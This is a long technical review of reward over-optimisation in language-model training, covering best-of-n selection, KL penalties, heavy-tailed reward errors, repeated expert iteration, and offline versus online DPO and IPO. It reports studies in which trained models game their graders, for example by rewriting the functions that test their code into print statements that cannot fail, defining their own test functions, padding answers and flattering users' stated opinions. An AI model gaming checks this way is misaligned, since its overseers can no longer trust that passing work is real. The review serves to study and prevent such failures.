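In Gao and colleagues' own runs, using a KL penalty gave the same gold reward as stopping an unpenalised run early, at the same KL divergence. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a larger penalty only made a run settle earlier on that curve. The penalty raised the proxy reward that PPO reached at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. The researchers warned that this result could be especially sensitive to training settings. The ensemble result is compatible with theirs, since a run that settles before its gold reward peaks shows no decline.

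### When does selection fail?

In the simplest model of a flawed reward, the proxy is the true reward plus independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward then rises in proportion to the proxy reward, by the factor

Var(true reward) / [Var(true reward) + Var(error)].

If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, half of any apparent gain is real, no matter how extreme the selection is. Under this statistical model the true reward never falls, but the measured gold reward did fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to responses that had moved outside the reward model's training data.

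The error may also sometimes be enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. When errors are normal, a very high score usually reflects a good response that also got a positive error, but when they are heavy-tailed, the more likely explanation is one huge error, which a mediocre response can get as easily as a good one. The paper proves that if such errors are independent of the true reward, and their tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, then keeping only responses above a score threshold stops helping as the threshold rises, and the average true reward of the kept responses returns to that of the starting policy.

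A KL penalty does not rule this out. Suppose a policy produces responses with errors above t with probability c/t, for some constant c. These responses add at least about c to the average proxy reward. As t grows, they become rarer in the new policy, and if the error is heavy-tailed, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero. A policy can therefore have a very high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would necessarily find such a policy. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent, and the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty lets the true reward grow without limit.

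The tested reward models appeared to have light-tailed score distributions. Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. An adversarial search for high-scoring texts found only very improbable ones. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the starting policy but raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't exclude rare, extreme scores.

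This does not explain the 2022 decline, which Kwa and colleagues think happened because the errors in those proxies depended on the true reward. Even light-tailed errors can do damage when they depend on the true reward. Suppose half of a summariser's outputs are good (true reward 1) and half are bad (true reward 0). The reward model scores both with normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for good summaries and 1 for bad ones. It ranks a good summary above a bad one 84% of the time. A random summary is good 50% of the time and the best of two is good 67% of the time, but the best of 100 is good less than 1% of the time, because at least one of the roughly 50 bad summaries almost always gets an error large enough to win.

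Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse such cases in general. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses whose proxy score exceeds a fraction u of the others. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, and a large n puts nearly all the weight on the top ranks. At n = 64, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A flaw that affects only the top 0.1% of responses has little effect until n approaches 1,000. V(n) can decline only if Q decreases somewhere, as it does near the top in the example above. When the true reward is bounded and the errors are independent, V(n) keeps improving under normal errors, levels off under Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, and eventually returns to the starting average under heavy-tailed errors. That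 return can be very slow. In one simulation with only slightly heavy tails, V(n) was still rising at n = 512, the largest value tested, so a rising curve doesn't show how V(n) behaves at larger n.

Knowing only the reward model's average error gives a much looser guarantee. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so it can multiply the reward model's mean squared error by at most n. If the root-mean-square error is ε on the starting policy's responses, it is at most ε√n on the selected ones. For rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, this allows an error of 0.1 at n = 100 and of 1, the full range, at n = 10,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that losses can grow this way in the worst case. It also proposes an alternative that regularises more strongly against improbable responses and has a guarantee that does not weaken as n grows.

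### Do newer and larger models behave the same way?

The rise and fall has reappeared in several later experiments. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, observed it with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter proxies, both within the range of sizes used in 2022. In some runs, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose with n and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K. For reinforcement learning, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that most of the standard methods it compared still over-optimised at each of three proxy sizes.

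A decline does not always occur, however. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and learned reward models, with 32 responses to each prompt, and found few failures, all in code generation. In a separate test, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets, and four reward models ranked them. When the reward models were given both question and answer, no curve showed a statistically supported decline. One reward model failed on the harder set when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. The drop largely disappeared when the input kept its usual layout with the question masked, so the unusual format may have caused it. These values of n are far below 60,000, so a decline at larger n remains possible.

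Better reward models still help. Aouad and colleagues, with their much larger gold model and n up to 8,192, found that the peak gold reward grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. This growth is slow, but it is the clear relationship with data size that Gao and colleagues looked for and did not find. Aouad and colleagues did not train a policy in their experiment.

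In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used DPO to train policies on fresh pairs of stories from the current policy. Frozen judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters chose the better story in each pair, and a 32-billion-parameter gold model evaluated the results. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. This agrees with the 2022 finding on proxy size.

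The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies declined earlier when a 4-billion-parameter judge wrote out its reasoning before deciding. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of a run of about 460 steps. With a judge that gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The first study locates the peak by KL divergence and the second by training step. A larger policy could peak after fewer steps but at the same KL divergence, so the newer result does not refute the older one. It does suggest that a stopping point suited to a small policy may be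 too late for a large one.

I have found no repeat of the full 2022 comparison, with PPO and best-of-n against the same proxies, at the scale of current models.

### From selected samples to a trained policy

If a policy imitated the best-of-n responses exactly, its true reward would lie on the best-of-n curve. Developers can therefore estimate the result of one round before changing any weights by having people or a better grader assess a sample of the selected responses. With n = 10, the round would move the policy at most 1.4 nats. A small n does not guarantee safety, since accuracy in Gui and colleagues' failing case was already past its peak at n = 10.

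A reward model that does well in best-of-n may do less well in PPO. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found this in some reward models that had started from a different model than the policy or had learned from prompts unlike those used in PPO training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while a PPO update also depends on how far apart they are.

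Training on the selected samples falls between these cases. The data come from a single round of selection, so the best-of-n curve describes their quality, including any padding or other exploit that selection made more common. But the trained policy is a new model that only approximates those data. Its responses may contain errors that the selected samples did not, and if developers use those responses for another round, the reward model will rank samples that were not part of the first experiment.

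## What happens when filtering and imitation are repeated against the same frozen reward?

One round of filtered imitation that keeps the top fraction q of samples can make no response more than 1/q times as likely. Expert iteration starts its next round from the policy this produces, so the limit applies again to probabilities that have already risen. After k rounds,

πₖ(y) ≤ π₀(y)/qᵏ.

With q = 0.1, six rounds can increase an exploit's frequency up to a millionfold, so an exploit that starts in one in a million outputs could end up in all of them.

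### Six rounds from one in a million

Suppose a trick always gets the top score from the reward model, and each policy imitates its kept samples exactly. The trick's share of responses then grows tenfold per round. It reaches 0.1% after three rounds, 1% after four, 10% after five and 100% after six. On a chart with a linear scale, the share would look flat for four rounds and then rise sharply, even though it grew by the same factor every round.

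Chance matters most in the first round. A draw of 100,000 samples will usually miss the trick, and later rounds will have nothing to amplify. If the draw includes one copy, the policy starts the second round using the trick in one of every 10,000 samples, and the trick takes over in only four more rounds.

Repeated best-of-n selection compounds in the same way. If a policy perfectly imitates the best of ten responses, the best of ten from that policy is distributed like the best of 100 from the original. Six rounds therefore match best-of-1,000,000 with only 60 samples per prompt. In the previous section's example, the gold reward peaked at n = 100 and returned to its starting level at about 5 million samples. With exact imitation, the gold reward would peak after two rounds and fall below its starting level in the seventh. The number of samples required limits how far best-of-n can go in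 practice, but it gives much less protection once training is repeated.

With a pass/fail grader, every response passes after one round of exact imitation, so later filters remove nothing. Genuine solutions and exploits keep the proportions they had among the first passing samples. Suppose the model uses an exploit once in a million attempts. If it genuinely solves the problem 10% of the time, the exploit ends up in about one in 100,000 responses and stays there. If it solves the problem only once in ten million attempts, the exploit ends up in ten of every eleven responses. The danger is therefore greatest on problems the model rarely solves, although a real network may apply an exploit learned on hard problems to easy ones.

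Restarting from the original model each round, as STaR does, doesn't reset the limit, because the training samples still come from the latest policy and an exact imitator of those samples learns the same policy whatever its initial weights. Mixing in trusted data, as Marks suggested, slows the growth. If half of each round's data is trusted and contains no exploits, the trick's share of responses grows fivefold per round instead of tenfold and levels off at half in the ninth round. Stopping the growth at q = 0.1 would take 90% trusted data.

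### One imitation step is a rescaled policy gradient

Expert iteration also has a close mathematical link to online training. Let p be the pass rate on one prompt, the total probability of all responses that pass. A basic policy-gradient method changes the weights in the direction that raises p fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), that direction is

∇p = Σ π(y) ∇log π(y), summed over passing responses.

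An imitation step instead raises the log-probability of the kept samples. If the current policy has just generated them, a passing response y appears among them with probability π(y)/p. The average step is therefore

Σ [π(y)/p] ∇log π(y) = ∇p / p,

which is the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give this derivation and a similar one for GRPO, whose step is ∇p divided by √(p(1 − p)) in the ideal case of many samples. *RL's Razor* (2025) makes the connection from the other side, proving that policy-gradient training on a pass/fail reward is equivalent to alternating between rejection sampling and fitting the policy to the accepted samples.

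All three methods push in the same direction on a single prompt. They differ in how much weight they give to each prompt:

| Pass rate | Basic policy gradient | GRPO | Imitation of fresh kept samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that dividing by the pass rate gives more weight to inputs on which success is rare. If the grader has a flaw, a rare pass on a hard problem is more likely to be an exploit. Imitation can therefore give more weight than GRPO does to the samples that most need checking.

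The large weights depend on how many samples are drawn per prompt and how the prompts are combined. With M samples per prompt, prompts without a pass contribute nothing, so the average weight becomes [1 − (1 − p)ᴹ]/p. For M = 8 and a pass rate of 1%, that is about 7.7 instead of 100. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that drawing more samples only reduces noise in the basic policy gradient, whereas in imitation it changes the objective. The table assumes that each prompt counts equally. If the developers instead pool all the passing samples, easy prompts supply more of them, which cancels the extra weight on hard ones. Singh and colleagues used a method in between, keeping at most ten solutions per problem.

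Expert iteration becomes more like online training as its rounds get shorter, and with one update per round the two are nearly the same. Expert iteration leaves out failed samples, while GRPO penalises them by subtracting the group average from every reward. This subtraction reduces noise but doesn't change the average direction of an update on fresh samples, so leaving out failures matters less than it may seem. Neither method penalises an exploit that the grader accepts.

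Longer rounds make a bigger difference. After the first update, the samples come from an older policy, and further updates pull the new policy toward a fixed set of responses. Once the policy matches them, learning stops until the next round. The 1/q limit comes from this stopping point. PPO-style training has no such stopping point because each new batch can push the policy further.

The pause between rounds also lets people inspect the data. In the example above, the trick makes up 1% of the data kept in the fourth round. A reviewer who reads 300 of those samples has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, two rounds before it takes over. The same review one round earlier would have a 26% chance of finding it. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises the trick on sight.

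### What happened over several rounds

Gulcehre and colleagues tested ReST on machine translation, using a frozen reward model that scored translations from 0 to 100. On a German–English dataset, supervised training reached an average score of 70.9. One round of sampling followed by four filtering steps raised this to 77.8, and a second round of sampling raised it to 83.1. Human raters preferred all the ReST versions to the supervised model, but their ranking of those versions did not match the reward scores. The results supported stopping after one round of sampling, even though the reward kept rising in the second. The researchers suggest that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the one that produced the original data.

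When the researchers added best-of-200 sampling to a ReST policy, the policy got the highest possible reward, more than the human reference translations got. At that point, the reward model's scores could no longer be used to tell a better translation from one that merely had features the model scores highly.

The same paper has the closest thing to a matched comparison between ReST and PPO. Both trained against the same reward model, with PPO using 24 million samples and the one-round version of ReST using 16 million. PPO's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues interpret the fall as potential reward hacking. However, PPO's reward was only 71.6, barely above the supervised model's. A policy that exploits a reward model should score highly on it, so this run may have trained badly instead.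 The researchers noticed PPO quickly learning to exploit BLEU and another automatic metric, BLEURT, but they don't report how ReST behaved at the same stage of training.

Singh and colleagues' version, ReST-EM, used pass/fail rewards on mathematics and programming problems. They trained Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 from the programming dataset APPS. In each round, they sampled 32 or 64 solutions per problem. Performance rose steadily with every round on the training problems, but not on the test problems. Later rounds brought small test gains on MATH, while the second round on APPS lowered scores on both its test problems and HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark.

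Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy overfits to a small set of problems, and that it overfits more on APPS because APPS has about a third as many. A widening gap between training and test results fits that explanation better than it fits reward hacking. A policy that memorises solutions does well only on problems it has seen, whereas a trick that exploits the grader on every problem would raise the test score too. Detecting such a trick takes a different grader, because new problems alone won't reveal it.

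Repetition also had benefits. A single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Resampling from the improved policy therefore helped more than collecting extra data from the original one, and developers who stop after one round to contain an exploit give up some real improvement. Restarting from the original model each round, rather than continuing from the latest one, had little effect on APPS results but substantially improved HumanEval results. Restarting can therefore limit unwanted side effects of training, but it doesn't limit what the model learns from the samples.

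Unlike those two projects, *reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment designed to produce hacking. The experiment put GPT-3.5 Turbo through 15 rounds of expert iteration on four sets of multiple-choice tasks that rewarded bad behaviour, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user had stated. In each round, the model produced five answers per prompt and trained on the highest-scoring ones, 100 from each set. By the end, it hacked 2.6 times as often on four sets of tasks it had never trained on, with increases ranging from 1 to 19 percentage points. In its written reasoning, it also referred more often to the user's beliefs and to how its answers would be evaluated. Every training sample came from the model itself, so selection and imitation were enough to spread the behaviour to new tasks. The post leaves PPO and DPO to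 future work.

How the samples are generated can matter as much as how they are filtered. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) took models through a sequence of exploitable tasks, and the model fine-tuned on each task generated the training data for the next. The last task, used only for evaluation, let the model tamper with its own reward. The paper compared ordinary expert iteration, which samples one attempt at a time, with a version that let the model make several attempts within one context until its reward reached a threshold. Such retries can lead otherwise honest models to hack. If a model can find an exploit by trial and error within a single sample, the exploit's probability in a single attempt no longer shows how often it will enter the training data.

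### Filtering with a flawed score instead of maximising it

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, tried two ways of combining a frozen process reward model, which scores each step of reasoning, with a check of the final answer. In the first, they added the step scores to the GRPO reward. The policy soon learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised the average step score, and the variety of its responses collapsed. In the second, they used only the answer check as the GRPO reward and used the step scores only to help select which responses to train on, favouring correct answers with well-scored steps.

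With the answer check alone, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 49.9% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding the scores to the reward lowered this to 47.3%, while two forms of the filter raised it to 50.6% and 51.7%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 23.6% to 15.7% when the scores were added to the reward. Compared with the original 23.6%, one filter raised accuracy to 25.4% and the other lowered it to 22.7%. The filter also raised the average score of RAFT++, an online method that imitates only correct samples, from 37.75 to 39.29 with eight samples per prompt.

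This suggests that a flawed score does less damage when it only selects among responses that a better grader has already checked, even if the selection happens at every step of online training. But the filter also penalized solutions with too many steps, which directly discourages padding. The version with added scores followed an earlier recipe that averaged the step scores, so some of its disadvantage may come from lacking this penalty.

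### Does hacking appear gradually or suddenly?

In online training, an exploit can spread only after the policy has produced it and the grader has accepted it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether these two rates predict which exploit a policy learns, and when. Their graders were language models that compared a mathematics answer with a reference solution. Some of these judges accepted worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of worthless answer, the researchers calculated its exposure:

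responses per step × probability that the policy produces it × probability that the judge accepts it.

Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded responses per step at the start of training. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, almost never produced such responses by itself, with only 19 of 174,760 matching any of the 14 patterns under study. The researchers therefore added the patterns to its fine-tuning data at different rates, then ran GRPO for 300 steps with 256 responses per step. Hacking appeared in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure spread first, while the judge's error rate alone predicted the first pattern in only six. The three runs without added patterns showed no hacking.

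The patterns spread after a long quiet period. Lyu and colleagues dated the onset from the first of two successive tests in which a pattern's share of wrongly accepted answers was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. By then, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for that pattern. Before onset, the 12 patterns that spread first earned rewards at only 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate on average. The number of steps to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long.

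That relationship differs from the compounding bound. Under exact imitation with q = 0.1, an exploit that starts ten times rarer takes over just one round later. In these GRPO runs, it would need about ten times as many steps to take over, provided the relationship holds that far. The bound describes the worst case and the GRPO result is a measurement, so the difference does not show that expert iteration learns rare exploits faster. Real imitation may also need many copies of an exploit before the network's behaviour changes, and Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

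Large rounds make the early exposure easier to see. The lowest exposure that led to hacking in the main runs was 1.92 wrongly rewarded responses per step. At that rate, a set of 19,200 samples, the size Chaudhry used, would contain about 144 such responses, all generated before the first update. GRPO would spread the same number over 75 steps and update the policy after each one.

Hacking appeared only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems. In several runs, another exploit that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one to spread, so patching the first may leave a stronger one in place.

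In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) saw a more abrupt change. They used GRPO to train two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems and gave them write access to the function that tested their code. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests but gained little, because their solutions failed the new tests too. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. Around step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This soon became the dominant behavior. The same three phases appeared with five random seeds for each model.

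The supply of rewarded honest solutions affected when hacking returned. The 4-billion-parameter model kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to hacking on them, though the smaller model did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, hacking returned sooner. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' result on hard problems and with the pass/fail calculation above. An exploit spreads most easily when few genuine solutions earn reward alongside it. In Wu and Tang's runs, however, the takeover also depended on finding a working version of the exploit, so counting early hacking attempts would not have predicted when hacking would take over.

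Zhao, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) report a similar loophole in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO for 200 updates on programming problems, where it could earn full marks by defining its own test function. Hacking rose from 0% to 49.8% under the system prompt used in training and reached 53.6% under a prompt that told the model not to hack. A KL penalty reduced hacking to 0% under every prompt, but it also limited useful learning. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 40.7% with the penalty, compared with 45.4% without it, though accuracy varied by several points between unpenalised runs.

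Zhao and colleagues avoided the trade-off by applying the penalty only to the model's behaviour without a system prompt, while training it under a different prompt. Hacking fell to 0.2% and accuracy reached 44.2%. They report rates at the end of training, so the experiment shows how much hacking the penalty prevented but not when hacking began in the other runs.

Results can also differ between online algorithms. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on a deliberately exploitable reward with GRPO and two related methods, DAPO and RLOO. With a 2-billion-parameter model, RLOO reached a high reward fastest, while GRPO was slowest and much more resistant to hacking. The ranking changed with model size. A finding that expert iteration hacks later than "online training" might therefore not hold for every online algorithm.

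No published experiment appears to compare when hacking begins under expert iteration and PPO-style training with the same frozen reward. Gulcehre and colleagues come closest, but they report only final results, and their PPO run barely raised the reward. Marks proposed a similar comparison in 2022. Such a comparison would need to use the same starting policy, exploitable grader and prompts for both methods, and plot the hacking rate against the number of samples graded, since one round of expert iteration can use as many samples as hundreds of GRPO steps.

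## Can a policy over-optimise a fixed set of scored responses?

Direct preference methods can over-optimise a fixed set of pairs, even though they use no grader during training. In PPO-style training and expert iteration, by contrast, an exploit spreads because a grader keeps rewarding it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, left open how over-optimisation would show up without a separate reward model, and whether a slight late drop in quality in one of its own experiments was a case of it. Later experiments found clear over-optimisation, often before training had used every pair once.

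### What the loss leaves open

For each pair, the DPO and IPO losses depend on a single number, the margin. For a preferred summary a and a rejected summary b, it is

h = log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − log[π(b)/π₀(b)].

The margin starts at zero and grows as a gains probability relative to b. The losses are

- DPO: log(1 + e^(−βh))
- IPO: (βh − ½)²

The DPO formula is a shorter form of the one in the first section. If many people judged the same pair and 75% preferred a, the average DPO loss would be lowest at βh = log 3, and training would settle there. With only one label per pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if everyone preferred a, so no finite margin minimises it. IPO's loss is lowest at a finite margin, h = 1/(2β). This is 5 when β = 0.1, so training stops increasing the margin once the probability of a relative to b has grown by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

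Neither loss determines the absolute probabilities of the two summaries. Suppose the starting policy assigns 10% probability each to a and b, and 80% to all other summaries combined. One trained policy gives a 40%, b 10% and the rest 50%. Another gives a 4%, b 1% and the rest 95%. In both, a is four times as likely as b, so the margin is log 4 and the loss is identical. But the second policy makes both recorded summaries less likely than they were at the start and moves the lost probability to summaries that nobody compared. Imitation does not allow this, because a policy that reproduces its kept samples exactly has no probability left for anything else.

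Rafailov and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Preference data cover a tiny part of the possible responses, and under mild conditions infinitely many policies reach the same lowest loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. They also demonstrated the effect in a small artificial task, where a policy makes three choices in a row from three options each. They first trained a small network to imitate three of the possible sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences that were in neither set. DPO's results varied considerably between repeated runs, as one would expect when many policies minimise the loss equally well.

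Real language models show the same drift. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred responses in their datasets fell during training, most sharply in the offline runs. The policies often met the objective by lowering the probability of the rejected responses even more. This drop is not always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers usually fine-tune the starting policy on preferred responses first, so almost any movement away from it makes those responses less likely. In their experiments, quality improved at first as this probability fell, then declined.

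Over-optimisation of this kind can happen without reward hacking. If PPO makes padded summaries more common, it does so because a reward model scored them highly. DPO, however, may make an unseen summary more common even though the same reward model would have scored it badly. Fresh sampling would let the grader score such a summary, which helps only if the score is correct. In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues credit online preference optimisation with exposing ranking failures that fixed comparisons can hide.

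### Quality peaks within one pass through the data

Rafailov and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss is zero once βh exceeds 1. They trained each combination of model size and method at seven values of β, where a smaller β let the policy move further from the starting model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

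For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a small β often did best after only 25% of an epoch (one pass through the data), or about 180 updates at a batch size of 128. Quality then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. Each pair appears only once in an epoch, so repeated examples can't explain the decline.

Smaller models did worse. Under the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point, and its performance peaked at a low level and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less, and with IPO little or not at all. IPO also kept the KL divergence lower than DPO or SLiC did at the same β, which fits its finite target margin. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on dialogue data, so the pattern isn't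 limited to Pythia or to summaries.

They also fitted the law that Gao and colleagues found for PPO, using win rates in place of gold rewards. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the PPO law. The fit therefore confirms that quality rises and then falls, but it gives little reason to think that direct preference methods follow PPO's curve in particular.

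Some of the decline probably comes from a flaw in the labels. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and in runs held closer to the starting model. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. But when they added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, it still over-optimised, possibly more than before, so length was not the only feature being over-optimised.

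Developers could avoid the decline by stopping at the peak, but the usual training statistics do not show where it is. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between the win rate and either the training loss or the accuracy with which the implicit reward ranked pairs. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, also call the loss on held-out pairs an unreliable guide to when to stop. Finding the peak requires sampling from the policy at several points in training and grading the results. The developer therefore still has to grade new outputs, though only a few hundred at a time, and the grades need not enter the training data.

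### The same loss with fixed and fresh samples

All of these runs were offline, so they can't show whether a fixed dataset makes over-optimisation better or worse. Tang and colleagues compared offline and online optimisation using the gold-model design from the first section, in which a frozen proxy trained on the same pairs as the offline policy evaluates the online policy's fresh responses. Their four datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The policies and proxies had 770 million parameters each.

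With both online and offline training, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Online training generally gave a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The gap between the peaks was large for summarisation and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Tuning does not explain this gap, since the researchers used one group of settings for online training but chose the best of several learning rates, β values and run lengths for offline training.

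They then tested five possible explanations.

To test whether the online policy did better because it learned from a wider range of responses, the researchers saved every pair from the online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy on the result. The new policy saw the same responses and labels, but on most datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline policy. Chat was a possible exception, with results much closer to the online run. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as the first section described, but losing just one or two batches made the training curves diverge. A small amount of shuffling did not harm the final trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but more shuffling lowered performance. Online training apparently helped because each batch came from a policy close to the one learning from it.

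Another possibility was that the offline responses were not good enough. Tang and colleagues generated new pairs from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and had the gold model label them. Training the starting policy on these pairs barely improved it. In theory, the trained policy should have outperformed the one that wrote the data, but the theory assumes that the data cover every possible response. They also tried pairs from different stages of the online run. A large difference in quality within pairs did not help by itself, but including at least one response from the starting policy in each pair did, which made the data close to on-policy for the first updates.

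The results gave little support to the third explanation, that offline policies wrote worse responses because they were poor at ranking pairs. A policy trained on pairs is also a classifier, and the offline policies did rank pairs less accurately than the proxy preference models, reaching about 70% on the training pairs compared with 70% to 90%. But the online policies, which wrote better responses, ranked the same pairs correctly less than half the time. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy had little correlation with win rate. An offline policy can therefore keep improving at its training task without writing better responses, so its training statistics give little warning when the responses stop improving.

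To test whether the form of the loss was responsible, the researchers replaced IPO with a best-of-2 loss, which ignores the rejected response and trains the policy to imitate the preferred one. The offline version is filtered imitation with two samples per prompt. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but on chat the offline version was as good or slightly better. Training on the shuffled online data now gave nearly the same curve as the online run, so for imitation, the choice of responses in the dataset mattered much more than when the policy saw them. This suggests that the full set of kept samples predicts what an imitator will learn better than a set of preference pairs predicts what DPO or IPO will produce.

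Tang and colleagues also tested whether larger policies would close the gap, by training policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peaks at about the same KL divergence, but still over-optimised. As policies grew, offline training on the shuffled online data came close to matching online training on two of three datasets, so coverage seems to explain more of the gap in larger models. The gap between ordinary offline and online training shrank much more slowly, and the experiment can't show whether it would close with further scale.

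### How much of the gap comes from fresh samples?

Gao and colleagues' warning about comparing methods at equal KL divergence applies to this comparison. The higher peaks are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the KL scale, but they show how good the best policy was, not how much either policy exploited flaws in its training signal. A method with a higher peak could still produce a worse policy if training continued too long.

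The models were also small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models might behave differently. They drew the evaluation prompts from the training data, so the results don't measure performance on new prompts.

The online policy's advantage is surprising because it had no additional human judgements to learn from and never saw the true reward. But the online runs had both fresh samples and a separate preference model, which the offline runs lacked. The experiment did not isolate the effect of each.

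Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tried to separate the two. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on dialogue data, using a gold reward model built from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For offline DPO, they trained the policy on the fixed pairs. For iterative DPO, they first trained an explicit preference model on those pairs, then ran three rounds of training. In each round, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, the preference model picked the best and the worst, and they trained the policy on those two responses with DPO. Iterative DPO performed better at both model sizes.

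The explicit preference model started from the same network as the policy and learned from the same data, but it was better than the policy at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its simpler output. It adds a single layer that turns the network's internal state into one number, whereas DPO expresses a preference through the probabilities of every word in both responses. When they flipped the training labels at random, the DPO policy could memorise all of them, but the explicit model fit them no better than chance. A policy trained directly on pairs therefore has more capacity to fit mistakes in its labels.

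They then used the explicit model in offline training, with a method called DP3O. It keeps the original pairs but replaces each all-or-nothing label with a mixture of that label and the explicit model's estimated probability. If the model estimates only a 60% probability that response a is better, training no longer pushes the policy to make the margin as large as possible. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model, DP3O closed 71% of the gap between offline and iterative DPO when outputs were compared with the starting policy's, and 40% when they were compared with the dataset's preferred responses. A good part of online training's advantage may thus come from the separate preference model, though fresh samples still seem to matter.

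The comparison changed when the labels were very poor. Zhang and colleagues reversed a share of the preferences at random and measured win rates against the starting policy:

| Labels reversed | Offline DPO | DP3O | Iterative DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 82.7% | 84.3% |
| 30% | 66.0% | 71.4% | 67.2% |
| 45% | 52.1% | 54.2% | 16.8% |

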